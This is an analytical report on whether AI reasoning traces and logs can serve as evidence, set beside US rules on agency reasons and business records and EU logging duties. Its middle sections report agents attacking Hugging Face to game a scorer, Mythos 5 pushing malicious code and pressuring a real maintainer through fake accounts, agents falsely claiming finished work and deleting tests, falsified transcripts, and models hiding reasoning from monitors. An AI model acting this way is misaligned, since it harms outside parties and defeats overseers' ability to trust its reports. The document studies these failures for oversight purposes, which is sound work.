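Part of the trace's advantage comes from the kind of question the monitor has to answer. If an agent answers D after reading a hint, the answer looks the same whether or not the hint influenced it, so a monitor without the trace has almost no evidence either way. The trace should help much less when the question is whether an agent opened Arya's file, because the monitor can check that in the platform's log.

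Giving a monitor more text can also mislead it. While monitoring OpenAI's own training runs, the researchers found a few cases where part of the agent's final response fooled the monitor. The agent had apparently written that part to persuade the model that graded its work.

In a preliminary experiment, Guan and colleagues also asked agents follow-up questions after a task and showed the monitor the reasoning the agents wrote while answering. This substantially improved the scores in many of the tests and, unlike the work on confessions, needed no special training. The result suggests that questioning an agent afterwards is worthwhile even if nobody takes its answers at face value, because the monitor can look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning it writes as it answers. The model still writes this reasoning after the event, so it may help a monitor detect what happened without correctly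 explaining why.

A company can also make its agents easier to monitor by choosing a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that such a model could match the abilities of a larger one that reasons briefly, but that it needs more computation to do so.

### Whether a useful trace has to be an explanation

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call the chance to monitor traces "new and fragile". Guan and colleagues list several things that could end it. Developers may reward short traces to save money, or they may train a model's final answers in a way that accidentally changes its reasoning. Larger models may depend less on their traces, and future designs may not produce readable reasoning.

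Guan and colleagues deliberately caused such a decline to see whether their tests would detect it. They rewarded a model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The traces shrank, some to single filler words such as "Weasel", and the scores fell sharply. In another run, they penalized the model only for mentioning three particular topics, and scores dropped on just one of the 13 evaluations. A narrow range of tests could therefore miss a training mistake that affects only a few topics.

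Barez and colleagues deny that traces are explanations. They set four conditions that a trace must meet to be a faithful explanation. Each step must matter to the answer, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the written reasoning. The trace must include every critical cause. And the reasoning must meet the normal standards of the field, such as logic or law, though Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly.

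They worry most about fields where mistakes can do serious harm. Of the 35 medical AI papers in their survey, 14 relied on the trace as an account of how the model worked. With so few medical papers, the exact share is uncertain.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use traces for monitoring, and Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't usually need faithful traces. Guan and colleagues call a trace monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict some property of the agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since even a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. A false trace can also be useful. In one trace from METR's experiment, the model falsely attributed a clue's arithmetic to a dream, but the trace could still alert a monitor.

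Someone deciding whether to stop an agent mainly needs to predict what it will do, and there is fairly strong evidence that traces help with this. But being able to predict an agent's choices from its trace doesn't explain why Arya lost the job.

Critics have also questioned how the tests define misconduct. In some tests, researchers instruct an agent to carry out a malicious side task alongside its real work, then check whether a monitor notices. If the agent tries and fails, the original label may mark the run as innocent. Flagging that run then counts as a false alarm, although most people would want to know about the attempt. Guan and colleagues ran into this problem and removed some of the ambiguous cases.

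They also looked at runs labelled as misconduct that their monitors hadn't flagged. In one group of tests, the tools were broken or essential information was missing, and some agents falsely claimed to have finished the job. The monitors did miss lies of this kind, which were so simple that they probably took no written reasoning. In the other tests, they found only cases where the label seemed to be wrong. This is encouraging, but checking disagreements can't reveal runs where the label and the monitor made the same mistake.

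### The records of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

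Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Outsiders rarely get access to either kind of record. The board gave them a second source to compare with the transcripts.

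The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. The order of events within one transcript is clear without times, but it is harder to establish which of two agents had an idea first. To test whether the collection was complete, the investigators traced 100 messages back to the transcripts of the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the collection contained the vast majority of the relevant activity. This kind of test can reveal missing transcripts, but not actions that left no trace in the messages or the transcripts. The agents also used other channels that the collection didn't fully cover.

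About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, so an investigator who treats every transcript as accurate could be misled about what some agents did.

Three people couldn't read over a thousand extremely long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the model covered up for other copies of itself, but it may miss the same problems in their reasoning that it would miss in its own.

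Human readers made mistakes too. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a term in many messages, was a stage of one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. Someone reading a company's old emails could make the same mistake, but could usually ask a former employee.

The traces were most useful for explaining motives. The messages alone showed that agents had attacked Hugging Face, but not why. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their exercises within hours of starting to communicate, so they did not need to steal them, as an observer might have guessed. They believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems held clues about how the software worked. OpenAI had apparently never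 switched on such a check, so much of the attack rested on a false belief, which a log of actions could hardly have shown.

The traces also showed that agents recognized the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. They joined anyway because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

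There is some reason to believe these accounts. People tend to trust an admission more than an excuse, and an agent that writes "this is unethical" before going ahead isn't making itself look good. The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, so they had less incentive to tidy it up. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee were in a similar position before 1993, when they thought nobody would read the transcripts.

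The investigators couldn't test the motives by experiment, though, because they had no access to the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. They couldn't rerun an agent without the false belief about the scorer to see whether it still joined the attack. Their account would therefore miss any influence that no agent wrote down.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had asked the investigators to add. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident itself. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the traces, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company,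 so the public version has paraphrases in place of several quotations.

Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cases they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their conclusions would have rested on far fewer transcripts.

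Anthropic also undercounted security incidents because its search was incomplete. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, it reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent that helped assemble those transcripts had missed some relevant ones, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap in August only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

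### Replaying an agent that attacked a real person

Investigators had more freedom to experiment after another incident that July. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the test also gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

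The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked because it believed this, the main problem was a factual mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with replays.

Agents on long tasks often replace the older part of their conversation with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either had the model continue the task with simulated tool results or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test. This let them see both what the model did and what it said from the same starting point.

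With about four pieces of added evidence, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every observed run. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Evidence that the maintainer was real made no visible difference, but an explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. This suggests that the attack didn't depend on the claim that he was simulated, and that the claim was at least partly a rationalization.

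The model may instead weigh the evidence properly when asked about it directly but fail to do so in the middle of a difficult task. It did sometimes write that the maintainer was simulated even after the summary had made clear that he was real. If it believed this while attacking, the added evidence hadn't removed the belief, so the replays can't rule out that the belief contributed to the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training may have worked better for direct questions than for long tasks, but they lacked the information about training to test this.

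Either way, the model's answers were poor evidence of what it did. The surveys in which Chinese judges play down precedent have the same weakness.

Other models had the same problem. Six of the seven that the researchers replayed often attacked even in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

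The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when the models were asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete the task.

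The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a model that argued for that conclusion had good evidence and less need of bad arguments. The count also comes from answers to direct questions, not from what the models wrote while attacking. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the traces from the attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These traces suggest a simpler failure, in which the models often wrote no excuse because they never raised the issue.

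When a model writes an excuse, a monitor may accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic studied a similar incident of its own involving Mythos 5 and concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behavior, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made the behavior look justified. This weakens the argument that monitoring doesn't require faithful traces. A false account does little damage if the misconduct stays visible, but it can mislead both the monitor and the investigator if it makes the misconduct look acceptable.

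The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its traces when it did not. The reasons are approximate because many traces mixed several.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
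|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

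GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of zero, so they look equally safe if we only count attacks. But their traces suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if it were easier. Reasoning traces can add this kind of information to a log of actions, provided that the stated reasons are the real ones.

Opus 5.5 may not be as safe as it looks either. The newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also more often suspected that the scenario was testing whether they act as intended. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly wrote in its trace that the tool results were fabricated.

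Mythos 5's trace raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the scenario was for, the model identified such a test 45 percent of the time. It may have suspected a test without writing that down, or the question may have prompted the idea. The researchers acknowledge the general difficulty that traces and answers both come from the model under investigation.

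In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that agents overstated their achievements in write-ups of their own research. These overstatements aren't rationalizations, because they misdescribe outcomes rather than reasons. They are also easier to catch, since someone can rerun the experiment and compare the numbers.

### Less written working and more suspicion

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless people intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had tracked this erosion in UK AISI's tests of new models. It reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

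One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. UK AISI measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before got beyond problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Both figures estimate how long a person would need, and the model may answer in seconds.

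This weakens METR's reassuring result with hard clues, which depended on models needing to write out the steps. But competition math may be a poor guide to other kinds of thinking. Dhoot and Hao's experiments also suggest that models often don't use such an ability even when they have it.

The developers' own reports agree with the institute's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has fallen significantly. A year earlier, Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's training runs and found no lasting decline, but they warned that two runs were too few to settle the matter.

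Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs, 凤凰网 reports. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, much as a police officer's conduct during an inspection is weak evidence of their conduct on an ordinary shift. The suspicion doesn't make the trace false, however. Researchers know about it largely because models write it in their traces, and they would be worse off if models had the same suspicion but left it out.

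Some models now also refer to the people reading their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in a trace that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching. A model can leave out its written reasoning if it can solve the problem without it, whereas the Federal Reserve's committee still had to discuss interest rates aloud after it learned that outsiders would read the transcripts.

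## How law treats late reasons and machine records

Courts have long assessed reasons given by people who knew someone would read them. A judge can't rerun a decision with one fact changed and seldom has hundreds of similar cases to compare. Courts have instead developed rules about which reasons to accept and which records to trust. Several American rules have been in use for more than eighty years.

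### The grounds an agency gave at the time

Between 1937 and 1940, the SEC considered a series of plans to reorganize the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company. Meanwhile, the company's officers and directors bought 12,407 of its roughly 159,000 preferred shares. The final plan would convert preferred shares into stock in a new company, and the book value of that stock was higher than what the officers had paid. The SEC approved the plan only after the company amended it to make the officers give up the shares they had bought, at cost plus 4 percent interest. The SEC accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price, but reasoned that courts treat managers like trustees, who may not trade in property they hold for others.

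The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), because courts had never banned managers from buying their company's stock merely for being managers. The SEC's lawyers defended the order on another ground, arguing that the agency's long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule, since managers largely control the timing. The Court agreed that the SEC could set stricter standards than the courts had, but the SEC hadn't claimed to do so when it made the order. Judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds that the record shows the agency relied on.

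The Court doesn't hold lower courts to this standard. If a trial judge reaches the right result for a wrong reason, an appeal court normally upholds it, because it could supply the right reason itself. So a judge swayed by sympathy, like those in the experiments on the general's appeal, may never have to account for that influence if the law supports the result. The SEC case was different because Congress had given the policy judgment to the commissioners, so neither their lawyers nor a court could make it for them.

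### A contrived reason and a late one

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents sued, complaining that the Commerce Department's file on the decision was incomplete, and the department agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. These showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office. His staff had first tried to get immigration officials, who don't enforce the Voting Rights Act, to request it. The Justice Department asked for the data only after Commerce had sought such a request.

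In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court voted five to four to send the decision back. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", but the Court also held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported adding the question. The case resembles the corrupt minister's sugar tax, where a defensible policy also came with a false explanation.

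Roberts kept the ruling narrow. Officials may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and political motives alone don't invalidate a decision. Courts normally look only at the agency's own file unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

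Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020) concerned reasons that the government gave too late. In September 2017, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Her main reason was that the program was illegal. A trial court found the explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to improve it. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then wrote a second memo that left Duke's decision in place and added policy reasons.

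The Supreme Court, again by five votes to four, refused to consider the added reasons. Nielsen could have explained Duke's reasons more fully, or made a new decision for new reasons, but she couldn't add new reasons to the old decision. The Court found Duke's own memo inadequate because she hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as work permits, or how far people had come to rely on the program.

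Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ban on late reasons was meant for lawyers defending an agency in court, not for the head of a department, and that it made little sense to ignore a cabinet secretary's explanation and then send the case back so that her department could explain itself. Roberts replied that the public should be able to respond to an agency's reasons when it acts, and that courts and opponents shouldn't have to deal with reasons that keep changing. Both arguments have some merit. But Nielsen could have put the same reasons in a new decision, and the Court would then have considered them whether or not they had motivated her.

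### Whether the rule makes agencies more candid

Critics of the Chenery rule say that it can produce better-written records without producing more honest ones. In the Chenery case itself, after the Court sent it back, the SEC again refused to let the officers convert their shares, this time relying on its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld that refusal in the second *SEC v. Chenery Corp* case in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that neither the order nor the evidence had changed. An agency that knows the rule can have its lawyers draft every respectable reason before it announces a decision, so even a thorough and correctly dated file may not show the commissioners' actual reasons.

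One reply is that testing honesty was never the rule's main purpose. Stack (2007) argues that the rule rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers, because it makes an agency's action valid only if the agency's justification is valid. The officials with the power to decide must commit to a justification, which opponents can then attack. An agency may also find that it can't write a lawful justification for what it wanted to do, just as a judge may find that an opinion "won't write".

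Some evidence suggests that agencies do more than rewrite their reasons. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott reported in 1990 that challengers obtained major changes in about 40 percent of the cases that federal courts sent back to agencies. Courts send decisions back for many reasons besides poor explanations, though, so their finding isn't a direct test of the Chenery rule.

The reply defends requiring reasons well, but it doesn't answer the criticism about candor. Ross gave his reason when he made the decision, as Chenery requires. The Court found that reason contrived because it could compare the reason with emails and memos that his department hadn't written to justify the decision in court.

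### Employers who change their explanation

Suppose Arya suspects that a company rejected her because she is a woman, which would be illegal. Under the framework from McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973), she must first raise a suspicion of discrimination, for example by showing that she was qualified and the job went to a man. The company must then state a lawful reason for its choice. A recommendation from the head of sales would usually qualify. Arya can then try to prove that the stated reason is a pretext.

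A change of explanation can help her do that. Suppose the chair wrote to Arya that Tim had more experience, but the company tells the court that he interviewed better. Someone looking for an acceptable reason may well try another when the first one fails, which someone who remembers her real reason has little need to do. In Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears Roebuck (2001), a federal appeals court held that an employer's different explanations at different times were in themselves evidence of pretext.

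The Supreme Court held in St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks (1993) that a jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation but doesn't have to. The employer might be hiding something embarrassing but legal, such as a favor to the head of sales.

The changes can also be innocent. The company may be adding detail rather than contradicting itself, or two committee members may have had different reasons. If the company's lawyer makes everyone agree on one explanation before replying to Arya, that explanation will be consistent whether or not it is true.

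The test is also better at catching lies than confabulation. Many federal courts ask whether the employer honestly believed the reason it gave, even if it was mistaken or foolish. Bortolotti's director, who sincerely believes she hired Tim for his experience, could give the same false account for years. Arya would need other evidence, such as how the company treated men with the same record.

A language model may, by chance, explain the same choice differently each time someone asks. These changes show that its explanations are unreliable, but they are weak evidence that it is hiding something.

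### Business records and records made for court

US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time the event happened. The business must have kept the record as part of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

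The business records exception to the hearsay rule rests on the idea that a business depends on its own records and loses money if they are wrong. A warehouse that overstates its stock, for example, can run out of goods. The exception also covers opinions and diagnoses, so a court could admit a committee's score sheets as well as a delivery log.

On the day it decided Chenery, the Supreme Court also decided Palmer v. Hoffman (1943), a case about a collision between a train and a car. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record. The Court excluded it, even though it was made soon after the accident and railroads routinely took such statements. Justice William Douglas wrote that the railroad's accident reports, unlike payrolls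 or bills, were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading".

Otherwise, a company could make any self-serving account admissible just by producing such accounts regularly. Later courts have mostly treated Palmer as a warning about motive, and it doesn't bar every accident report. But it does distinguish how soon someone wrote a record from why they wrote it, which people easily confuse.

Notes that the writer never expected a court to see can be especially revealing. At Timothy Foster's murder trial in Georgia in 1987, prosecutors removed all four eligible Black jurors and gave reasons unrelated to race. Years later, his lawyers obtained the prosecution's file, in which someone had highlighted the Black prospective jurors' names in green. In Foster v. Chatman (2016), the Supreme Court relied on this file and the prosecutors' shifting explanations to find that they had removed at least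 two of the jurors because of race.

Routine record-keeping is only a rough guide to accuracy, though. The emergency doctors' notes were routine too, and the templates and payment rules that were part of that routine probably caused many of the false entries.

### Machine evidence in US courts

US hearsay rules apply to statements by people, so a platform's automatic record that an agent opened a file at 10:14 generally isn't hearsay. The company mainly has to show that its logging system works properly. Courts have more difficulty with a machine's conclusions. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, summarizes an article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No rule clearly prevents this testimony. A human expert offering the same opinion would first have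 to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods.

The committee that drafts federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

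Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move ahead. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that it had redrafted the rule to cover only AI and planned to consult technology experts in the fall about whether the rule was needed. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a party could use other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

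As of late 2026, Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The committee would have to publish the new draft for comment again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The redraft is still useful as a list of what judges may want to know. Under its explanatory note, courts should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result, although the party offering it may overcome this by showing a low error rate.

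Arya wants to know why the agent put Tim ahead, and an error rate doesn't show that. If validation tests show that the people a screening agent shortlists usually do well in the job, its rankings are useful evidence of who is likely to succeed, but the agent could still have put Tim ahead because of the referral. The redraft also covers only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. It isn't clear whether that includes a reasoning trace that a party offers to prove why an agent did something.

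Bellin suggests instead extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied. The committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Lawyers could ask a model the same question a thousand times, but its answers would be later accounts, with all the weaknesses that experiments have found in such accounts.

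The existing exceptions don't all depend on cross-examination, though, and the one for business records seems a natural starting point for traces. An agent writes its trace routinely as it works, partly because it needs the text to do the task, so the trace looks more like a payroll record than like the engineer's statement. The comparison would weaken if developers trained models to write traces that look good in court.

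### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that employers use to screen job applicants. It divides responsibility for logging between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
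| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls, generally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs it controls, generally for at least six months |

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products.

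The Act's logging duties cover events rather than reasons. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes to it. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Logs for these systems must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result, but not why the system found the match.

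Article 12 doesn't define an event, so a regulator might treat a stored reasoning trace as part of the log. But the article doesn't require a model to write a trace, or a developer to make one readable. A company that runs its recruiting agent on a closed model may hold only an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and it has to keep only the logs under its control. It must keep those for at least six months, so if Arya sues after eight months, the company may already have deleted them legally, unless another law required it to keep them.

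The Act does address reasons in Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation is produced after the decision, and its author may never have seen the reasoning trace. Article 86 applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the amendment also postponed the classification rules, so the article will probably do little for applicants before December 2027.

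California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. But LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could therefore report promptly that its agents had attacked another company and still lack the records to show how it happened. Even the Hugging Face investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions.

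### Keeping traces readable

A duty to keep traces is of limited use if models stop writing them or people can't understand them. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI whose conduct people can't scrutinize undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make models more capable if doing so makes them harder to scrutinize. They begin with the attacks of 2026, including the one on Hugging Face and a case in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

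Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew and intended. A false tip to the police may be a mistake, a reckless guess or a deliberate lie, and investigators may not be able to tell which from a log of the message alone. They can look for a human suspect's emails and question colleagues, but an AI agent's reasoning trace may be the only record of what it was trying to do.

Some kinds of accountability don't depend on motive, however. If an agent damages a company's servers, a court could make the developer pay because its precautions were inadequate, or lawmakers could make developers liable for such damage regardless of fault. An event log might be enough evidence in either case. Losing readable traces would do more harm where the agent's purpose matters, or where a developer needs to know why an agent misbehaved to prevent a recurrence.

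In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if models kept reasoning in human language, but a developer may abandon it if other designs perform as well at lower cost. Their "monitorability tax" is the cost of keeping models monitorable compared with the benefit to society. Depending on the size of this tax, they suggest voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy or international agreements, with ways to check that developers comply. Whatever its size, they want developers to publish tests of how monitorable their models are, and governments to prepare to verify compliance.

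The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Google, recommended similar norms in its January 2026 brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It said developers should publish monitorability tests, prefer designs that need written reasoning, and avoid training traces to "look nice". The group qualified most of these recommendations with "all else equal" and allowed that other considerations might outweigh them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed the first norm when they reported that their newer models were less monitorable, but the norms didn't prevent the decline.

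The brief also does not recommend that developers publish their models' traces, because public attention could push them to make the traces look better. Lawsuits could create the same pressure. If courts regularly order developers to hand over traces, a trace in which a model admits wrongdoing becomes expensive for its developer, which then has a reason to train its models not to write such admissions. Courts could reduce this risk by letting a few independent experts read traces in confidence, but a developer that expects to lose a case because of a trace would still prefer a cleaner one. A rule against training models to write innocent-looking traces, with penalties for developers that break it, would address the problem more directly, but regulators would need access to training records to enforce it.

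## What an agent log can and cannot prove

Suppose a court orders the company to give Arya's lawyers everything it stored about the agent that ranked Tim above her. They receive the platform's event log, the agent's transcript with a readable reasoning trace, and the answer the agent gave when the recruiter asked about the ranking. The record they should rely on depends on what they want to prove. The table covers five claims that an overseer, such as a court, a regulator or the company itself, may want to prove.

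| Claim | Best record | Record that looks sufficient but isn't | Check that would expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | The platform's event log | The agent's summary of its work | Compare the log with the files and systems the agent changed |
| What it had been shown | A copy of its full input, saved before each step | The source files as they are today | Rebuild the input from the logged tool results and compare |
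| Why it acted | Replays with one factor changed | A plausible reasoning trace | Change the stated reason and see whether the agent still acts the same way |
| Whether it knew the act was forbidden | The rule in its input, plus a trace that mentions the rule before the act | Its answer when someone asks later | Replay the task with the rule removed or made more explicit |
| Whether anything is missing | Records from a separate system | A log with no visible gaps | Look for the separate system's entries in the log |

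The agent's summary is the quickest record to read, and a busy user may read nothing else. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent. In one session, the agent was supposed to convert a set of software tests. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, mentioned the deletion in its trace, and then announced that it had converted the tests. Comparing the files before and after would have revealed the deletion. The true rate may be higher than 2 percent, because a problem missing from both the trace and the summary is harder to find.

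An event log is most useful when the act is plainly wrong. Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring only an agent's actions as a baseline that works for tasks where harmful actions are "obviously incriminating", such as deleting a customer database. Ranking one applicant above another is an ordinary act, so the log can prove that the agent did it but not that its reason was bad.

### Several causes at once

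Investigators who look for the reason an agent acted may stop at the first plausible one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework to prevent this, based on methods from aviation and other industries where accidents usually have a chain of causes. The framework has three categories. System factors, such as training or the developer's standing instructions, stay the same from one task to the next. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as its wording, the tools available and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent notices things, understands them, decides or acts. The paper uses the term "cognitive errors" for what an investigator can observe in the agent's output, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

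In Arya's case, training that led the model to favor referred candidates would be a system factor, and the referral line in Tim's file would be a contextual factor. The agent made an error of observation if it overlooked the link to Arya's work history, and an error of understanding if it took the referral as proof of experience.

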